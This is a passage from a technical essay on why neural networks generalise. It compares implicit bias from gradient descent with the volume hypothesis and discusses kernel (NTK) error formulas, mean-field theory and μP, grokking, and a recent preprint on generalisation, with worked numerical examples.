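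The argument for a basic theory can still work if simplicity is measured by circuit size instead, because a small circuit always has a short description. Take a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, each of which combines two signals. Naming a gate's type takes 4 bits and naming its two sources takes 11 bits each, so 26,000 bits describe the whole circuit. With 50,000 training examples and 99% confidence, the Occam bound then limits the generalisation gap to 42 percentage points, which is loose but not vacuous. To apply this to a real classifier, however, someone would have to find a circuit this small that matches it. The theorems linking weights to circuits also concern the smallest weights that could compute a function, and training may find much larger ones.

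## Whether the preference comes from gradient descent or from the architecture

The experiments with random weights bear on trained networks only if training finds each function about as often as random sampling does. Many researchers have assumed that it does not, and that among the many weight settings that fit the data equally well, gradient descent tends to reach ones that generalise. This tendency is called implicit bias or implicit regularisation. The rival volume hypothesis holds that the weight settings that generalise take up most of the space of settings that fit, so almost any method of finding a fit would tend to find one that generalises.

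The four-step argument for a basic theory works with either view, because its theorem applies to a simple function however it was found. But we can't predict when the preference for simple functions will disappear without knowing where it comes from. A new training method should do little to weaken the preference if it comes from the architecture, but if it comes from gradient descent, a different step size or different starting weights might remove it, and the behaviour of random networks explains little about trained ones.

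The volume hypothesis is also incomplete by itself. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that whether a weight setting generalises depends on the new data as well as on the network. The hypothesis leaves open what the functions with large volumes have in common, which Pakman et al. think is simplicity.

### Drawing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it without using gradients. Their guess-and-check method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. Slides for the work, titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the network as a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given between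 2 and 32 training examples. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training data did not guarantee good generalisation.

The training sets were tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function that labels images at random fits 16 two-class examples about once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 600 images, the chance is one in $10^{600}$. Networks that favour simple functions can do better, but not by enough to make large training sets practical.

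Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD among networks with similar training losses. They first rescaled the weights so that larger outputs alone could not lower the loss. Guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses, and according to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping by loss. The researchers also tried methods that search near the best weights found so far, which can handle more images and ten classes. These methods also did about as well as SGD, but according to the slides, they don't directly test the volume hypothesis.

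Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are large enough that the loss and its gradient almost vanish once the network classifies the training images correctly, so training effectively stops early. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNet networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number leaves this network's classifications the same.

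They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified the training images perfectly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. Typical weights that fit the training data therefore generalise worse than the ones SGD reaches, at least for such small training sets. Guessing labels at random gives 50% accuracy. SGD beat that by 46 points, and the networks found by guess-and-check beat it by about 33. On this easy task, the architecture and the random weights accounted for a large part of the first-order effect.

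In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling function by function. They trained networks many times and recorded how often SGD found each function. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the same data would give that function, using formulas for infinitely wide networks to avoid sampling. A Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution of random weights would choose each function with this estimated probability. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with differences that depended on the training settings. Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. The agreement is evidence that SGD and random sampling favour similar functions, but not that they generalise equally well at ordinary widths.

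### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the conflicting studies used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images for their comparisons with guess-and-check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used far more data and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. In many of their tasks, the most common test performance among well-fitting weights matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. In one task, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

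To cover the range between these studies, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, another method from physics. It moves through weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Every visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the algorithm tends to reject moves towards combinations with higher estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are in the right proportions. The algorithm doesn't rely on random sampling to find rare combinations, but the longest run still took 645 hours on several graphics processors.

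Each weight in the networks could only be +1 or −1. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the basic network, which had 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
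| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew, although in a few cases it rose between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

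A shrinking gap in percentage points supports this less than it seems to, because the gap between any two methods must shrink as both approach perfect accuracy. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results show that random networks become much better than guessing with a few hundred images, but they don't show that gradient descent stops mattering. Networks with two-valued weights also need a modified form of gradient descent, so the figures may not apply to ordinary networks.

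### Why a random fit can generalise

A short calculation shows how guess-and-check could work in a network that can memorise anything. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute the target function exactly. These weights fit every correctly labelled training set, so at least a share $p$ of all weight settings fit. A setting with a true error above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average over training sets, such settings therefore make up at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$ of those that fit. It follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, a random fit satisfies

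$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{p}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The number of weights doesn't appear in this bound, so the question is how large $p$ can be. In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues gave an answer for weights with a limited set of possible values, assuming that some narrow network, the teacher, computes the target. A wide network can contain a copy of the teacher. The copied units must have the teacher's weights and be unaffected by the other units, which can compute anything.

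Suppose the network has ten layers of 1,000 units, the teacher has ten units per layer, and each weight takes one of four values, including zero. Copying the teacher into the network fixes the 1,000 incoming weights of ten units in each layer, or about 100,000 weights in total, and leaves the other 9.9 million free. Then $\ln(1/p)$ is about 139,000, and with a million examples the bound on the error is about 14%. Counting all ten million weights would give a vacuous bound.

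In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the argument to weights that can take any value in an interval. The set of weights that copy the teacher exactly then has zero volume, so they let each copied weight vary slightly and require the teacher's output to be stable under such changes. They also allow wrong labels by adding units to the teacher that memorise the exceptions. If a fixed share $\alpha$ of labels is wrong, their bound on the error is roughly the network's width times $\alpha$, ignoring other factors. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, this gives about 10, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

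Madhow and Wang study random fits because networks generalise under many combinations of optimiser and loss, which makes explanations tied to one combination suspect. Their theorem supports the view that the architecture is enough to produce the preference, provided a small network explains the data. But their bound gets looser as the network gets wider, so it can't explain why widening a network often helps. They also acknowledge that nobody could train a network by sampling random fits.

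### One missing number in a matrix

Matrix factorisation is a simple setting in which theorists can compare both explanations. A linear network with two layers computes $W=AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are its weight matrices. Suppose it has to learn the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & ?\end{pmatrix}$$

from the three known entries. Any number fits in the last place. If the matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 1.

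Gradient descent finds nearly this answer if $A$ and $B$ start with very small random entries. As in the deep linear networks described earlier, strong components grow before weak ones. At the start, the errors on the known entries form a matrix with singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62, and the corresponding components of the weights grow like $e^{1.62t}$ and $e^{0.62t}$. If both begin at 0.001, the weaker one is only 0.014 when the stronger one reaches 1. The product is therefore close to rank one when it starts to fit the data, and the missing entry ends near 1. Smaller starting weights bring the entry closer to 1, and large ones weaken the preference. This dependence on the size of the starting weights is one form of the difference between rich and lazy training.

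If gradient descent instead adjusts the four entries of $W$ directly, starting from zero, the missing entry stays at 0 because it doesn't affect the loss. This model and the layered one can both represent every two-by-two matrix, and both use gradient descent on the same loss, but they fill in the missing entry differently. The preference for low rank therefore comes from the combination of gradient descent and the architecture. It is useful only if the true matrix has low rank. If the missing entry were really 0, the model without layers would be right.

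With guess-and-check, the result depends on the network's width and depth. When the two-layer network has a very large number of hidden units, each entry of $AB$ is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become almost independent, so fitting the three known entries gives almost no information about the fourth. In a deep network, the product of many random matrices usually stretches one direction far more than the others, which makes it close to rank one. If the network is deep enough, most draws that fit the known entries therefore put the missing one near 1.

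In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that, for matrix factorisation, guess-and-check generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. They also proved that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well in the two-layer linear case. These results show that the volume hypothesis does not always hold and that gradient descent is not always necessary.

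Experiments on images don't match these directions. Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference to guess-and-check, while depth made it worse. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped random networks and depth had mixed effects. Nobody can yet predict from the architecture alone whether making a network larger will improve a typical fit.

The effect of width was clearer for gradient descent. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD improved as networks got wider, even though the chance that random weights fit the data stayed the same. Wider networks trained by SGD also kept new images further from the boundary between classes, while width helped networks with random weights only slightly. A 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues suggests a reason, though it covers only linear classifiers. If a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual classification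 loss approaches the boundary with the largest margin. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), Vardi describes implicit bias as widely believed to be a key factor in generalisation, though theoretical understanding of it remains limited.

### Gradient descent without the noise

One suggestion is that the useful bias comes from the noise that random batches add to SGD. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) reports that SGD found solutions with larger surrounding volumes than gradient descent without noise, and that such solutions had lower test error. The tests covered a simple image task and a linear network.

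Geiping and colleagues (2021) showed in a more realistic setting that good generalisation doesn't require the noise from random batches. They trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set for every step, with an adjusted training procedure and an explicit penalty on large gradients, and reached an accuracy comparable to that of SGD. However, the penalty may supply a bias similar to the one that noise would have provided. Both methods also follow gradients, so the comparison can't test whether gradient descent itself is necessary.

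Pakman and colleagues' small networks did not need such a penalty. Full-batch gradient descent had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of their 18 comparisons, although many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

### Flat minima and the size of the step

Another possibility is that gradient descent prefers flat minima, low-loss regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trace the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997 and consider the link between flatness and generalisation fairly robust, despite counterexamples. Flatness also tightens PAC-Bayes bounds, and it fits the volume hypothesis because flat regions occupy more of weight space.

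Dinh and colleagues raised a basic objection in 2017. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing the function, but the curvature of the loss changes. Take a network with one hidden unit that computes $a\max(bx,0)$, and train it to output 1 when $x=1$. For positive $b$, the loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. It is zero whenever $ab=1$, and the largest curvature there is

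$$\lambda = a^2+b^2.$$

At $a=b=1$ the curvature is 2. At $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ it is about 100, although the network computes the same function. Raw curvature therefore can't determine how well a network generalises.

However, gradient descent does limit curvature. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues called the behaviour described earlier the "edge of stability". With step size $\eta$, the largest curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ and stays there, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods.

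The small network shows how overshooting can lower the curvature. Let $r=ab-1$ be the current error. One step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the two weights to

$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2=(a^2-b^2)(1-\eta^2r^2).$$

With extremely small steps, the imbalance hardly changes during training. With $\eta=0.1$, the curvature limit is 20. If the weights start near a solution with a slightly higher curvature, the error flips sign at each step and grows. These growing errors reduce the imbalance, and with it the curvature, until the curvature falls below 20 and the oscillation dies away. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues gave a more general account for deep networks, where oscillations act on average like a penalty on curvature.

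So the step size does affect which weights training reaches. But in this example every solution computes the same function, so lower curvature doesn't improve performance on new data. To explain generalisation using the edge of stability, theorists would have to show that in real networks, limiting curvature also changes the function in a way that suits natural data. A measure of curvature that ignores rescaling of the weights would help. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, sharpness scaled to the size of each weight was among the best predictors of the generalisation gap, but this correlation doesn't show that limiting curvature changes the function in the required way.

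That argument may have to depend on details of the architecture. On a parity task with two relevant inputs, the flattest two-layer ReLU networks all provably generalise if the first layer has no bias terms. If it does have them, at least one of the flattest networks gets every unseen input wrong.

The link between volume and generalisation also depends on the amount of data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) asked why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that a larger dataset gives, even though those networks also fit the small dataset. They argue that, among the low-loss weights for the small dataset, these networks occupy only a small volume and worse networks occupy a larger one. Adding data changes the loss and shrinks the regions that were large. This supports the volume hypothesis as an account of which solution training finds, but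 it also means that the solution with the largest volume need not generalise best.

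## Calculating test error before training: kernels and wide networks

Theorists can calculate the error kernel regression will make on new data without running it, whereas neither the volume nor the flatness of a solution gives such a figure for a network. A very wide network can behave just like kernel regression, and the calculation shows when a model with unlimited parameters will generalise. Its main limitation is that it assumes the network's internal features never change.

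### From a network to a kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$, and $\theta_0$ for the starting weights. If training keeps the weights close to $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximate network is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how strongly each weight affects the output for $x$, and it acts as a long, fixed list of features of $x$.

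Now train this network on squared error by gradient descent with very small steps. Each training example $(x_i,y_i)$ moves the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its error. The output on any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

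The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting the error on one input shifts the output on another. The weights no longer appear in the equation. If the outputs start at zero and training continues until the network fits every example, the result is kernel regression with kernel $K$ and no ridge penalty.

Wide networks stay close to their straight-line approximation because many small changes add up. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

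$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and all the weights start at sizes around 1. Changing one weight by a small amount changes the output by about $1/\sqrt m$ times that amount. If all $m$ units change together by $1/\sqrt m$, the output changes by about $m\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}=1$, which is enough to fit a label. With 10,000 units, each weight has to move by only about 1%. The hidden features barely change, so the gradients and the kernel barely change either. Chizat and colleagues named this the lazy regime.

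### A formula for the error

The test error of kernel regression depends on how the kernel fits both the inputs and the task. For a given source of inputs, the kernel has eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, or modes, which are uncorrelated functions with an average square of 1, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Any target can be written as $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$, and the labels may also contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave a simple derivation of an error formula that goes back to work by Sollich in 2001. The first step is to find the positive number $\kappa$ that solves

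$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n.$$

Each mode then has a learnability $L_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$, which is the average fraction of that mode that the method recovers from $n$ examples. The expected squared error on a new noisy label is

$$\text{test error}=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left[\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\right].$$

Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the learnabilities always add up to exactly $n$, so a kernel can improve on some modes only by getting worse at others. The rest of the derivation is not rigorous because it replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones, a step that theorists have justified by experiment. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the formula reduces to the earlier one for linear regression with independent features.

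Suppose a kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 50 noiseless examples. Then $\kappa\approx0.024$. The strong modes have a learnability of about 0.98 each, which accounts for 9.8 of the total of 50. The weak modes account for the remaining 40.2, or about 0.04 each. The factor in front of the bracket is about 1.29.

With 50 examples, the test error is about 0.0007 if the target is a single strong mode and about 1.19 if it is a single weak mode. The second error is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, because the method recovers only 4% of the weak mode and fits all 50 labels exactly by using a mixture of other functions that are wrong elsewhere. With 500 examples the error on the weak mode falls to 0.52, and with 1,000 to 0.01. But 1,000 is close to the total number of modes, where double descent peaks. The factor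 in front of the bracket is now about 100, so label noise with a variance of only 0.01 would bring the error back up to about 1.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. The kernel of an infinitely wide network can memorise any labels, but it generalises well if most of the target lies in modes whose eigenvalues are well above $\kappa$. The formula therefore gives a quantitative answer to the first-order question for this class of models.

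### Predictions for real images

The formula requires the kernel's modes and eigenvalues. Researchers used to obtain them by building and diagonalising a very large matrix of similarities between images. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortcut for kernels whose value stays the same when both inputs are rotated together, which include the NTKs of fully connected networks.

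The method measures the variance $\gamma_i$ of the images along each principal direction and rescales each coordinate to variance 1, giving $z_i$. The modes are approximately products of Hermite polynomials, which are adjusted powers such as $z$ and $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. The eigenvalue of a product is the product of the corresponding variances, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the total degree. If two directions have variances of 0.3 and 0.05, the eigenvalues of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1z_2$ are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.015 times their respective constants.

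For such kernels, a simple function is therefore a low-degree polynomial in the directions along which the images vary most, and these are the functions the kernels learn from few examples. This derives the simplicity bias from the architecture and the data, as critics of the four-step argument asked, but only for models with fixed features.

Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and treat it as a hypothesis to test on other data. Natural images are not Gaussian, but the method still predicted how test error falls with more data on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic set resembling CIFAR-10. On ImageNet images it also predicted how many examples the kernel needs to learn particular polynomials, including the constant factors. Predictions for real tasks require labelled data, because the coefficients $v_i$ must be estimated from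 it. The method predicts the result of learning from a given dataset, but doesn't explain why people's tasks consist mostly of strong modes.

The theory is well supported for very wide networks and less so for others. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared NTK regression with trained wide networks on a toy problem. The inputs were ten points on a circle, and each of the kernel's ten modes was used in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to $n$ exactly for the kernel and approximately for the networks, across several depths and nonlinear functions. Karkada and colleagues also trained fully connected networks whose features could change, and these learned the polynomials in the predicted order. This supports the theory's account of what is simple, but predicting the order of learning is a much weaker result than predicting the test error. Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 case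 for a theory, cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is also nearly linear in the weights, so kernel calculations may be more useful there than in training from scratch.

### What fixed features cost

Ordinary networks often do better than their own tangent kernels. According to Simon and colleagues, estimates based on linearised networks often overstate how many examples a task needs. The rule that learnabilities add up to $n$ shows how large the difference can be.

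Let each input have $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and let the target be the product of two of them, such as $x_3x_{17}$. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all pairs of coordinates alike, so all $d(d-1)/2$ products have the same learnability. Their sum is at most $n$, which gives

$$L\le\frac{2n}{d(d-1)},\qquad \text{test error}\ge(1-L)^2.$$

With 1,000 coordinates there are 499,500 pairs. From 50,000 examples the kernel learns at most a tenth of the target, so its error is at least about 0.81, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The error can't fall to 0.25 until the kernel has about 250,000 examples. This bound is rigorous because it doesn't use the Gaussian approximation.

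A network can learn from fewer examples than the kernel by identifying the two coordinates that matter. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that a two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD learns such a product from a number of examples that grows as $d$ times a power of $\log d$. Doubling $d$ therefore roughly doubles the data the network needs, but quadruples what the kernel needs. During training, the weights on the two relevant coordinates grow until the hidden units respond mainly to them. This works only if the gradient carries some information about which coordinates are relevant, and it carries very little for the larger parities described earlier.

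### Scaling the output so that features change

Whether a wide network learns features depends on a single factor in its definition. If $1/\sqrt m$ is replaced with $1/m$ in the network above, changing one weight by about 1 moves the output by only about $1/m$, so all $m$ weights have to change by about 1 to move the output by 1. The features therefore change substantially at any width. The learning rate has to be larger to compensate for the smaller effect of each weight, and the output at the start is close to zero because the random contributions of the units nearly cancel.

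Around 2018, several groups worked out this limit for two-layer networks and called it the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces many interacting objects with their average effect. The theory follows the distribution of weights across all the hidden units rather than each unit separately. This distribution adapts to the data during training, whereas it barely changes in the lazy limit. Theorists call training that adapts in this way "rich".

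The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat's group in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match the output of one with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a constant. With a constant of 0.1, the weights of its hidden units grew and turned until they clustered around the directions used by the three-unit network. The loss also fell with a constant of 30, but the weights hardly moved.

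Test error is harder to calculate for rich training, in which the network learns features. Theorists have solved particular cases, such as targets that depend on a few directions in Gaussian data, and have shown that networks need fewer examples than kernels in those cases. But they still have no general formula, like the one for kernels, that predicts a feature-learning network's test error from the dataset and architecture.

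### A learning rate that carries over to larger networks

The $1/m$ scaling did lead to a practical prediction. By 2021, theorists had extended it to networks of any depth, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu turned it into μP, the method described earlier for reusing a narrow network's settings on a wide one. μP is meant to make every layer's features change by a similar amount at every width.

The rule for hidden layers follows from a short calculation. Suppose a unit receives signals from $N$ units in the layer below, and training uses Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The starting weights are random and of size about $1/\sqrt N$, so their contributions partly cancel and the unit's total input is of order 1. The changes made by training add up, because each weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss given the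 signal it carries. One step therefore changes the total input by about $\eta N$, so $\eta$ must shrink as $1/N$ to keep this change from growing with $N$.

For example, if the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.004, the hidden layers at width 8,192 should use 0.000125. The weights applied to the raw input keep the same learning rate, because the number of inputs doesn't grow with the width.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by tuning a language model with 40 million parameters and using the rescaled settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training it. This is a successful prediction made before training, but it is about the best settings, not the error.

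### Chan's partial retraction

μP was central to Lawrence Chan's change of mind about deep learning theory. He had already accepted it as an exception to his criticism, but had put it down to Yang's individual genius. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he wrote that he had since learned where it came from. Researchers at Google Brain had earlier studied how signals pass forwards and backwards through deep networks with random weights, and their results included special cases of Yang's main theorem. Chan concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that practice confirmed. He now recommends it to mathematically inclined students who ask what to study.

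The retraction is limited. In the comments, Chan called μP the "main (or only) concrete application of deep learning theory", and in the post he said that nothing in the mean-field literature addresses the core puzzles raised by the random-label experiments and by Nagarajan and Kolter. One commenter thought μP merely finds the parameter values that keep activation sizes stable.

The derivation above supports both of them. It uses widths, signals and step sizes, but not the true labels or new data. The learning-rate rule would be the same for a network trained on random labels, so by Zhang and colleagues' test it can't explain generalisation. But the derivation does show that theorists can predict something useful about large networks from simple principles, which Chan had doubted.

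Some researchers think the mean-field limit will eventually say more about generalisation. In the comments on Chan's earlier post *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob mentioned unpublished work with Kaarel Hänni and wrote that mean-field theory can explain generalisation from polynomially many examples for any mechanism that a small circuit can encode. That would connect mean-field theory to circuit size as a measure of simplicity. So far the claim covers only Bayesian learners, and the network need not find the same mechanism as the circuit. Vaintrob's collaborator, commenting on the retraction, added that the proof is not fully worked out and may need an extra condition on the weights. If the proof succeeds, it will weaken Chan's objection, but someone would still have to extend it to gradient descent.

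### Grokking as a test

The long delay between memorising and generalising in grokking looks like a natural test of the difference between lazy and rich training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the network begins in the lazy regime and fits the training data with its initial features, much as kernel regression would. It generalises badly if those features don't suit the task. The features keep changing slowly after the training loss is low, and test error falls once they suit the task.

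This account predicts that the delay should grow when experimenters scale up the network's output, which makes training lazier, and shrink when the initial kernel already fits the task. The delay also requires enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that training and test error fall together from the start. Kumar and colleagues found the expected behaviour in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent. They used no weight decay, so it could not explain the delay. They also reported supporting evidence from MNIST and small transformers. Vaintrob adds that mean-field theory recovers the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition, the best-studied case of grokking, while the NTK does not.

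These results are good evidence that a change from lazy to rich training can cause grokking, but they don't show that all grokking has this cause. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves that a model with completely fixed features can have an arbitrarily long delay between reaching a low training loss and performing well on new data.

A small example shows how. Suppose such a model learns two components. The training error of the fast one starts at 1 and shrinks as $e^{-t}$, while that of the slow one starts at 0.01 and shrinks as $e^{-t/1000}$. By $t=5$, the sum of their squares is below 0.0002. On new inputs, however, let the fast component lower the score of the correct label by 0.5, and let the slow one eventually raise it by 1. After the first few moments the score is about

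$$0.5-e^{-t/1000},$$

which becomes positive at $t\approx693$. If every new input has this same score, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at that moment, although the score has been rising smoothly and no feature has changed.

Amir constructs a family of models in which the delay grows without limit while the jump becomes ever more sudden. The squared error on new data barely changes during the jump, but accuracy can still rise abruptly because it depends only on the sign of the score. An abrupt rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence of an abrupt change inside the network. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to measure whether the kernel changes, or change the output scale as Kumar and colleagues did.

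### A theory that allows the kernel to change

In a May 2026 preprint, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo claim to have a theory that holds even when features change a great deal. They use it to derive a training method that reached grokking about five times sooner.

They start from the equation for the NTK but let the kernel $K(t)$ vary during training. Let $g(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs on the training examples. For squared error, it is the list of current errors divided by $n$. At each moment, training changes $g$ by a linear rule, so there is a matrix $P(t)$ with $g(t)=P(t)g(0)$. They define

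$$W=\int_0^T P(t)^\top K(t)P(t)\,dt,$$

and the total fall in training loss is $g(0)^\top W g(0)$. Patterns of error that $W$ maps to zero form what they call the reservoir, and the directions along which training did reduce the loss form the signal channel.

Their first theorem is that nothing in the reservoir affects any prediction on new data. The kernel is $K=JJ^\top$, where $J$ describes how the training outputs respond to the weights. If $W$ maps a pattern $h$ to zero, then $J^\top P(t)h$ is zero at almost every moment, so this pattern of error never moved the weights. Training can change predictions on new inputs only by moving them. The argument works for any architecture whose output is smooth enough in its weights, a condition that ReLU networks do not strictly meet.

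The theorem is correct, but it explains less than the preprint suggests. Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to noise that sits in the reservoir when the network interpolates. In the lazy limit, a network that can fit any labels must have a kernel matrix of full rank, so $W$ also has full rank and the reservoir is empty. The network has then fitted all the noise through the signal channel, and whether this does harm depends on how strongly those directions affect new inputs. Litman and Guo's second bound covers directions along which the loss fell only a little, but it contains a factor for that same effect on new inputs. Amir explicitly separates two reasons why a direction may have little influence on new data, which are that training hardly moved along it or that the movement hardly carried over.

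Another theorem, about the signal channel, states that under squared error a fixed matrix converts the changes in training outputs over a run exactly into the changes in test outputs, however much the kernel moved. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the test changes calculated this way had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones and a relative error of 16.5%. This is evidence that the calculation works outside the lazy regime. But the matrix depends on the kernel between training and test inputs throughout the run, so nobody can compute it until training is over. When the kernel stays fixed, the theory reduces to the kernel formula, and it adds nothing to that formula for predicting error before training.

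Litman and Guo also argue that SGD suppresses noise within the signal channel. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in every batch, while the random differences between batches push them back and forth. If each push is one unit, then after 10,000 steps the consistent pushes add up to 10,000 units, but the random ones typically add up to only 100. But SGD trains on the same wrong labels repeatedly, so their effect is also consistent. To control this effect, the theorem assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients by an amount of order $1/n$. A network that has memorised a wrong label has almost no gradient left on that example, but the gradient would be large if the network had never been trained on it. The assumption therefore looks hard to satisfy in the cases where networks memorise, which are the cases that made generalisation puzzling.

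### The fivefold acceleration

The training method is easier to assess, because it makes a claim about performance. For each batch, Litman and Guo estimate how much a step based on all but one of the examples would reduce the loss on the one left out. For a batch of $b$ examples, this leads to a rule for each weight. It should change only if

$$\mu^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of its gradient over the batch and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. With 65 examples, a weight moves only if its mean gradient is more than an eighth of the standard deviation. In practice they add a version of this rule to AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay.

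They tested it on a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97 from a quarter of the possible pairs. With the new rule, the network reached 95% accuracy on the other pairs at step 5,950, compared with step 29,450 for AdamW. Both runs used the same architecture, data and optimiser settings, which isolates the effect of the rule but doesn't show how much sooner AdamW would have generalised with settings chosen for speed. On another task, solving a physical equation from noisy starting data, they tuned AdamW's learning rate, and the new rule's advantage over the best AdamW run was a factor of 2.4. When they fine-tuned a small language model on preference comparisons, 30% of which they had reversed, accuracy on clean comparisons rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

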